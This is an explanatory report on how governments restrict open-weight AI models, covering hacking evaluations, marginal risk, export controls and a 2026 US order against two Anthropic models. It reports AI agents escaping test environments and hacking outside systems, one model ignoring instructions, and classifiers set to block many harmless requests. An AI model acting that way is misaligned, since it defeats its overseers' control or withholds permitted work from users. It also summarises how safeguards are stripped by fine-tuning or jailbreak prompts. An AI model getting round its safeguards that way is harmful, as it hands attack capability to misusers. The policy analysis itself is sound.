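# State restrictions on open-weight AI models, and on the staff and firms that make them, after security incidents

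## What it means to publish a model's weights, and what a state can restrict

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. They can then run the model, change it and share it, and the company that made it cannot recall it. Many of the strongest AI models of 2026 are open-weight, and most of these are Chinese. Governments have begun to look for ways to stop such releases or to keep control of the people and companies behind them, usually after an incident that made a model look dangerous or like a national asset the country was about to lose. What they can achieve depends heavily on whether the weights are already public.

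### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns one piece of text into another. The weights are the constants in that calculation, billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines them as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. The weights and some code are enough to run the model without the training data, which developers mostly keep private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. "Open-weight" is therefore more exact than "open source", the term the press tends to use.

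A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. People use it through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs) without receiving the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems that a company keeps for internal use to releases of weights, data and code together. A model can also be hosted and have its weights published. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the leading Chinese developers, sell hosted access to models whose weights they also give away.

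A large model is much easier to download than to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At about four bits, or half a byte, each, they come to 1.4 terabytes. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) that the files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, take up about 1.56 terabytes. It calculates that a hobbyist would need at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the parameters. Those machines would still lack the fast connections between chips that a data centre has. K3 has 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, but uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so each step uses about 104 billion parameters. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token.

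For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Vast.ai, which rents out such hardware, notes in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory to run the model. Moonshot's figure is presumably higher because it allows for serving many people quickly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. The Chinese reporter 崔 (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, points out that the same model's speed and cost can vary widely with the chips and the inference code, the program that applies the weights to a user's request.

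So on the day a frontier model is published, the people who can use it are cloud companies, businesses, well-funded groups and anyone willing to rent the hardware. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Some smaller models can run on home computers. When home users rushed to install DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, most of them were running reduced versions, some of which fit on a Mac mini. DeepSeek had made these versions by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a big one.

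### The day of publication

The launch post on the Kimi website offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot met that deadline. For the eleven days before the weights came out, the company could watch how people used K3, block a customer, patch a fault or switch the model off. Once the weights were public on the evening of the 27th, it could do these things only on its own servers.

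Providers of hosted models commonly run separate programs that filter inputs and outputs. These filters are not part of the weights, so publishing the weights does not release them. A developer can include filters with the download, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. DeepSeek has reached the same conclusion about its own releases. According to *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026), a policy the company published in December 2026 requires it to test every model it plans to open, and to do so without the safeguards of its hosted service.

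That leaves the safeguards trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with weapons. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can remove these by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off the safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make the job tedious.

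One partial remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to restore. Some teams have sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons this way, but one attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight series, did not work. Nobody yet knows whether the method can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Users also regularly find prompts that get round a hosted model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree, with safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models. It adds that attackers can study an open model to find weak points in similar closed ones. The provider of a hosted model, however, can see the misuse and respond. Tse and colleagues point out that the maker of an open model cannot monitor its use or trace a harmful output to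 a person, and a corrected version helps only if downstream users choose to install it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. A government order against a hosted model can therefore take effect the same day, while an order against a publisher of weights affects only later versions and leaves existing copies running.

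### Who publishes, and why

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave it a score of 337 on an index of model capability, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model. A closed model had first reached 337 about three months earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, scored 323 and was about six months behind. These are gaps between public releases, and the closed labs may have had private models at that level sooner. Even so, the three-month lag is shorter than the estimates of six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues were still citing.

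Many other developers release open-weight models that rank below the leading ones. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, highlighted autumn releases from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Nvidia and the American startup Reflection, and France's Mistral released its largest model yet in October. Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the preceding year, according to 褚 (2026), in *海外开源模型重新提速*. Eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Mozilla counts seven of the eight as Chinese-built.

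Webster offers several reasons why Chinese companies give away models that are expensive to train. Open release puts their technology into workflows around the world and may steer customers towards Chinese cloud services. DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025 showed startups how well open release attracts investors and staff. Chinese firms are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve a large public while training the next model, and open release lets others run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, three days after K3 went online, because it lacked computing power. Its release statement, 月之暗面's *Kimi K3开放日* (月之暗面 is Moonshot's Chinese name), gives the aims of the release as speeding the spread of frontier AI and advancing research, though it also mentions that computing power was tight.

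Reflection's motive was partly the Chinese lead. The company had planned to build on others' Western open models, but its founders say they decided to train their own after DeepSeek released V3 and no Western equivalent followed.

DeepSeek's December policy sets limits on its commitment to openness. It assigns each new model one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek may release a model weaker than the best existing open one once it passes the relevant safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open one needs further analysis and the approval of an internal committee, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. At the top tier, where a model matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is far enough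 below the company's own red lines. These limits are self-imposed, and 刘 doubts that such promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

### The incidents that bring states in

The events that have led governments to act differ in what they reveal. A bypassed safeguard, where someone gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, is newsworthy in a hosted model because the provider had claimed to be in control, but it is close to normal in an open-weight model.

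Use in an attack is more serious because there is a victim. The best-documented harm from open weights so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making it. For text models, the main worry is hacking. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could well push Beijing to tighten control, and considers this much more likely than a crackdown driven by fear of dissidents, whom the state can already trace online.

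An escape from a test environment happens when a model under evaluation gets out of the sealed computer system meant to contain it and acts on systems outside. Opinions differ on whether this has much to do with open weights. DeepSeek lists loss of control among the four risks it checks before publishing. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. An escape during testing matters to a regulator because it can happen before release, when publication of the weights can still be prevented.

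In other cases the state fears losing something valuable. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights has the same thing as someone who downloads an open model's, but without the maker's consent. A rival can also distill a model, which requires only access to its answers and copies its abilities rather than its weights. Neither copying nor distillation is very controversial when the model is open. Brand and Lambert mention that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models.

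Finally, a country can lose engineers to jobs abroad or a company to a foreign buyer. In April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots. Some observers whom Brand and Lambert trust think a later Chinese proposal on technology exports was meant to prevent similar sales.

### The model, the person and the firm

A state can respond by restricting the model itself. It can require tests or a licence before release, forbid publication, or order a provider to withdraw a hosted service. The United States order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models is one such restriction. These measures work best before the weights are published.

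A state can restrict people by controlling who may leave the country, who may work on a model and for whom. Exit bans are the bluntest of these controls. The reasoning is that published weights carry a model's abilities but not everything its builders know about making a better one. Some of that knowledge gets out anyway, since Moonshot released a detailed technical report with K3, but a report can't pass on the builders' experience. Restrictions on people can affect later models but not the one that is already public.

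A state can restrict the firm in more ways, including through its ownership, customers and suppliers. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI and the GLM models, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order keeping DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. Neither measure removes existing copies of the models from circulation. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs, a difficulty that rarely arises with ordinary suppliers.

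### Export licences and deemed exports

Many of these restrictions borrow from export control law, which states created for weapons and sensitive equipment. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. Most goods don't need one. For those that do, the exporter applies to the licensing authority, which considers the item, the destination and the recipient, then grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. The rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as objects, so sending a file can be an export.

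In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country or last country of citizenship, as Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021) explains, and reading a blueprint, talking about the technology or learning a technique under an expert's guidance can all count as release. For example, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may require the same permission as passing it to that person in China. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed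 exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

Export controls on a model's weights could also restrict who may work at an AI laboratory, since laboratories employ many foreign nationals. If the government controlled the export of the weights to a particular country, a company might need a licence before an engineer from that country could open the files, even in its California office.

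## The national security arguments for and against restricting release

Before it restricts a model, a government needs some idea of how much harm publication would add. This marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. (Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.) Harm that people could cause anyway, with other models or with no model at all, is included in both amounts and cancels out, so a dangerous model can still carry little marginal risk.

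### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals carry out ten serious ransomware attacks a year in some country, at a cost of $10 million each, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Alpha, a developer in that country, has a model that would help criminals carry out five more attacks a year if it were published. The marginal risk of publishing it is therefore $50 million a year.

Now suppose a foreign company, Beta, has already published a model that is about as good. Criminals are using it, and there are 15 attacks a year. Alpha's model would suit a few of these criminals better, so releasing it would raise the number to 16. The marginal risk of Alpha's model is now only $10 million, although the model hasn't changed and the country is worse off than before.

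Many claims that a ban would be pointless rely on this arithmetic. But if neither company has published yet, each can say that the other is about to, and that its own release would therefore add only $10 million in harm, even though the two releases together would add $60 million. A government that can stop only Alpha prevents $10 million in harm if Beta goes ahead. Two governments acting together could prevent the full $60 million.

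Marginal risk can also be negative. If security teams used Alpha's model to prevent three of the 16 attacks, there would be 13 attacks with the release and 15 without it, so a ban would cost the country $20 million a year.

Nobody has figures this good for a real model. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk from open weights to justify restrictions, and advised the government to keep monitoring. That judgement was about the models of 2024, and two years later an open model could write working attacks on recent versions of Firefox.

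### Help for hackers

The argument for restriction with the most test evidence behind it concerns hacking. Supporters argue that a strong model lets people break into systems they could not have broken into alone, that some of these people have nothing as good now, and that a developer who has published the weights can no longer monitor them or cut them off. They conclude that publication will lead to attacks that a hosted release would not, and that a state can prevent those attacks only by acting before the weights are published.

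Two government bodies that test AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 together while it was still only a hosted model. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

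The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Over ten attempts, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models had each done so six or seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

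The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. Ordinary criminals can't do that, so GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, is the better comparison for judging marginal risk. K3 completed about six more steps than GLM-5.2 on this one network.

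The next big open release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was more worrying. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, and on 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights. The security firm Irregular later ran the model through 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

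Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes some time before users receive them in an update. The model worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, which many criminals can afford. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page.

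The best reply is that defenders can use the same models. A security team that finds a flaw first can fix it for every user at once. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's hosted model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted hack by OpenAI models in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

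But the defenders who found those 10,000 flaws used a closed model, so defence does not always need published weights. Open release matters most to the people whom Anthropic and OpenAI leave off their access lists. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. An open model also lets a company search its own code for flaws without sending that code to anyone.

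Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open-weight model probably depends on how fast people install fixes. Firefox updates itself within weeks, but some hospital and factory equipment goes unpatched for years. Its owners gain little from a model that finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders with early access to closed models have a head start that lasts until someone releases an equally capable open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls this preparation time. To measure it, AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks and the same simulated networks, then checked when a closed model had first matched the best open one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same idea to broader tests, including science, mathematics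 and programming. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier CAISI study.

The research institute Epoch AI also tracks the gap, and collects its estimates of general ability in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking separately. The newest hacking result, from December 2026, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

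| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
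| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | General | 64 days |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the testers chose different tasks and partly because the gap grows each day until the next open release, then shrinks suddenly. A four-month gap is a substantial difference in ability, which Epoch AI compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

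The evidence that open models are catching up is mixed. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026, and in December it thought the gap had stayed about the same. In general ability, there is no clear trend. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

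Even if the gap stays constant, the abilities that anyone can download keep growing. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, about five months later, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3, which was already free to download, as having similarly strong abilities to build complete attacks.

Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need the best model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison.

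### Whether safeguards survive retraining

Most of the case for restricting release depends on the fact that safeguards have so far not stayed in place after publication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warned in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can bypass an open model's built-in safeguards, and research since then has not found a dependable remedy.

"Unlearning" tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues conclude from the research that it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that very little retraining has defeated even the best methods. A model that learns well from prompts can also regain the knowledge from one. Tse and colleagues find some newer ideas promising, including safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has shown that those work on a frontier model.

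Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seemed more robust. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reported that models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them the missing subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on this by reproducing the same apparent resistance, with few resources, in a model without the filtering. The paper suggests that the filtering itself may contribute little or nothing. It also shows mathematically that a model can contain no information from a harmful dataset and still learn the harmful behaviour quickly.

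Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no stated bad purpose. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and AISI had also found weak safeguards in earlier Chinese open models.

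The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards. This lowers the number of casual misusers but offers little protection against a determined group, which needs only one person who can remove the safeguards, or a copy of the model that someone else has already altered.

### Biological and chemical weapons

One argument for restriction is that a state should block a release that makes an attack with weapons of mass destruction even slightly more likely, even if an attack remains very unlikely. Some people would like to cause mass deaths but lack the expertise. A model that can answer specialist questions and help when an experiment fails may supply part of it. If the weights are public, no provider can refuse these people's requests or notice what they are asking. Because one successful attack could kill a great many people,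 even a tiny increase in its likelihood is a large expected harm. In a hypothetical case, a release that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by one in 10,000 would add 100 expected deaths a year.

There is less evidence on biological risks than on hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers, not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

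Sceptics reply that comparable tools already exist. Much of the relevant knowledge is in textbooks and journals, and older open models without safeguards can explain it. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that do not come with a downloaded model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) makes a similar point about hacking, noting that researchers can already find, without such models, many of the flaws that Mythos finds.

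This reply is strong against restricting a model that is only slightly better than those already public. It is much weaker when a model can do something new, such as guiding a beginner through a step that used to take years of training. A hosted model with the same ability isn't a comparable tool if its provider would refuse the request and ban the customer. Defenders also can't catch up as they might in software, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a security update.

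For these reasons, biology may be the area where a state has the best grounds to act before it has proof. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China may come to consider models that pose such risks "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

### A gift to rival armed forces

Publishing a frontier model's weights lets anyone, including a hostile government, use the model without paying the high cost of training it. That government's armed forces can run it on their own computers, fine-tune it on secret data and use it in a war without fear that the provider will cut them off. Supporters of restrictions argue that if the model gives a military advantage, publication gives the enemy that advantage too, so a state should treat the weights as it treats other sensitive technology.

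The views of Chinese strategists support part of this argument. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that these strategists value open weights because government offices, banks and the military can run the models entirely offline. A Chinese army unit can run an American open model offline as easily as a Chinese one, and the Pentagon can likewise use Chinese models.

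How much a rival gains from published weights depends on whether it already has better models. When Amazon published Ergo in December 2026, China already had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the index that Raschka uses. Ergo may have had some specific use for the Chinese military, but it can hardly have transformed the military's abilities. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads that index, would help a rival more. A senior engineer at Z.ai made the same point about China's best models, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them, and that the United States, which does, has stronger models of its own.

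Supporters of openness answer that a country gains more in users and influence by releasing its models than it gives away. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, through which China offers developing countries access to its models. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

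Some Americans make the same argument about their own country's models. A contributor to Just Security, a national security law site, warns that simply shutting down American open-weight development risks "getting the answer backward", because open AI is likely to become a basic layer of the world's digital infrastructure. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter urging the US government not to impose broad restrictions on open models. Many of the signatories have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells chips used to run those models.

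The value of this influence is hard to judge. A government can threaten to cut foreign customers off from a hosted model, but not from weights they already have. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, say only that wide adoption of Chinese models "may reshape" patterns of reliance. Still, users who need updates, cloud services or technical help have some reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. The influence argument is therefore strongest for a country that releases a series of good open models, and a single release would bring little influence.

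### A model nobody can switch off

The last argument for restriction is that a model could cause harm even if nobody deliberately misuses it. AI agents sometimes act against their instructions, and if an open model starts to do this, nobody can shut down every copy. Proponents add that as models become more capable, one that misbehaves might copy itself to new machines or resist attempts to stop it. They conclude that a state should prevent the release of any model that has not been shown to be controllable.

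In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases of agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. These cases are evidence that agents can misbehave, but in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases the models were running on the developers' own computers. Being able to switch the models off did not prevent the escapes, though it could limit what happened afterwards.

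Large open models are also easier to contain, at least for now. A copy of Kimi K3 that spread itself would have to find powerful servers and keep using them without the owners noticing. Each owner can still turn off their own machines, even if nobody can turn off all of them. Smaller, more efficient models would be harder to contain.

The best reply is that outside researchers can inspect an open model for hidden or dangerous behaviour. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on having the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and ran a wide range of tests on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it was still available only as a hosted service, and they could run only a selection of their hacking tests.

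However, a developer could allow inspection without public release by first giving the weights only to AISI, CAISI and a few universities, then publishing them only if those testers found nothing alarming. Z.ai's two-week delay was a partial version of this, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the testers as security partners the company had vetted itself.

### Why Beijing has allowed open release

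The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and every argument for restriction applies to China too. Webster inferred in August 2026 that Chinese officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and offered several hypotheses about why.

Webster doubts the common guess that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents start using them against the Communist Party. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Developers also train political limits into the weights, and the strongest models need expensive hardware.

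The doubt seems justified, at least for political organising inside China, though some of the reasons for it are better than others. The evidence on retraining implies that a dissident with technical help could remove the political limits, and cheaper models can write leaflets well enough. But the censors mainly control distribution, and a model that writes good leaflets doesn't help anyone post them unnoticed. Webster adds that if discontent became strong enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

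Webster thinks hacking is a more plausible trigger for restrictions, but expects the threshold to be higher than many foreigners assume. China was already very exposed to American spying and sabotage before anyone published these models. A better open model adds to that risk only if some attacker has the skill, money and motive to strike China and lacks only the model. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could also damage the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did.

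Webster asked what Beijing would do if an open model matched Mythos. Within about two weeks Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, and in November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to the newer Mythos 5. The government stopped neither release. This is consistent with the view that capability alone won't trigger a ban, but officials may simply have been slow to react. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

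Cheung and Wang give more weight to what China gains from open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five percent of America's computing power. Publishing a model's weights lets developers elsewhere improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. The Chinese government counts economic development and independence from foreign suppliers as part of security, so officials may regard open release itself as a security measure.

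On biological weapons, Webster thinks that even a frightening demonstration might lead Beijing to demand safer training data and firmer refusals rather than a ban. Officials could plausibly respond that way, but these measures seem unlikely to make published weights safe, because such safeguards have held up badly under retraining.

Webster also points out that company strategy can look like state policy. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably to sell more cloud services, and then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Neither decision is strong evidence of what the government wanted.

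The remaining hypothesis is that China can safely wait to restrict releases because it is behind. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI produces an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably meet it first, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases. Webster puts the lead at roughly six months, the common view in Silicon Valley. That is still about right for hacking, but in general ability Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public model when its weights were released. American companies may have had equally strong models in private for longer, but Beijing can learn from accidents with those models only if it hears about them.

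## The June 2026 United States order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. Anthropic hosted both models and had not published the weights of either.

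### An executive order without licences

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and computer security. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for examining new models.

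Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause covers publication as well as development and release, so it also applies to open weights. But it only stops officials from reading a new licensing power into that part of the order, and does not remove any power the Commerce Department already had under export control law.

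### From launch to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both models launched on 9 June and are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

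Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials, who suggested a call to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

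Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of Friday 12 June. Officials tried for hours that morning to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but failed. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. Anthropic left them running until it received a written order at 5.21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

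The order came as an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. A letter takes effect at once, without the delay of changing the rules for all exporters, which BIS must publish and sometimes opens to comment first. BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026).

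Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a congressional committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler explained that such a letter does not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review the licence applications that companies make afterwards.

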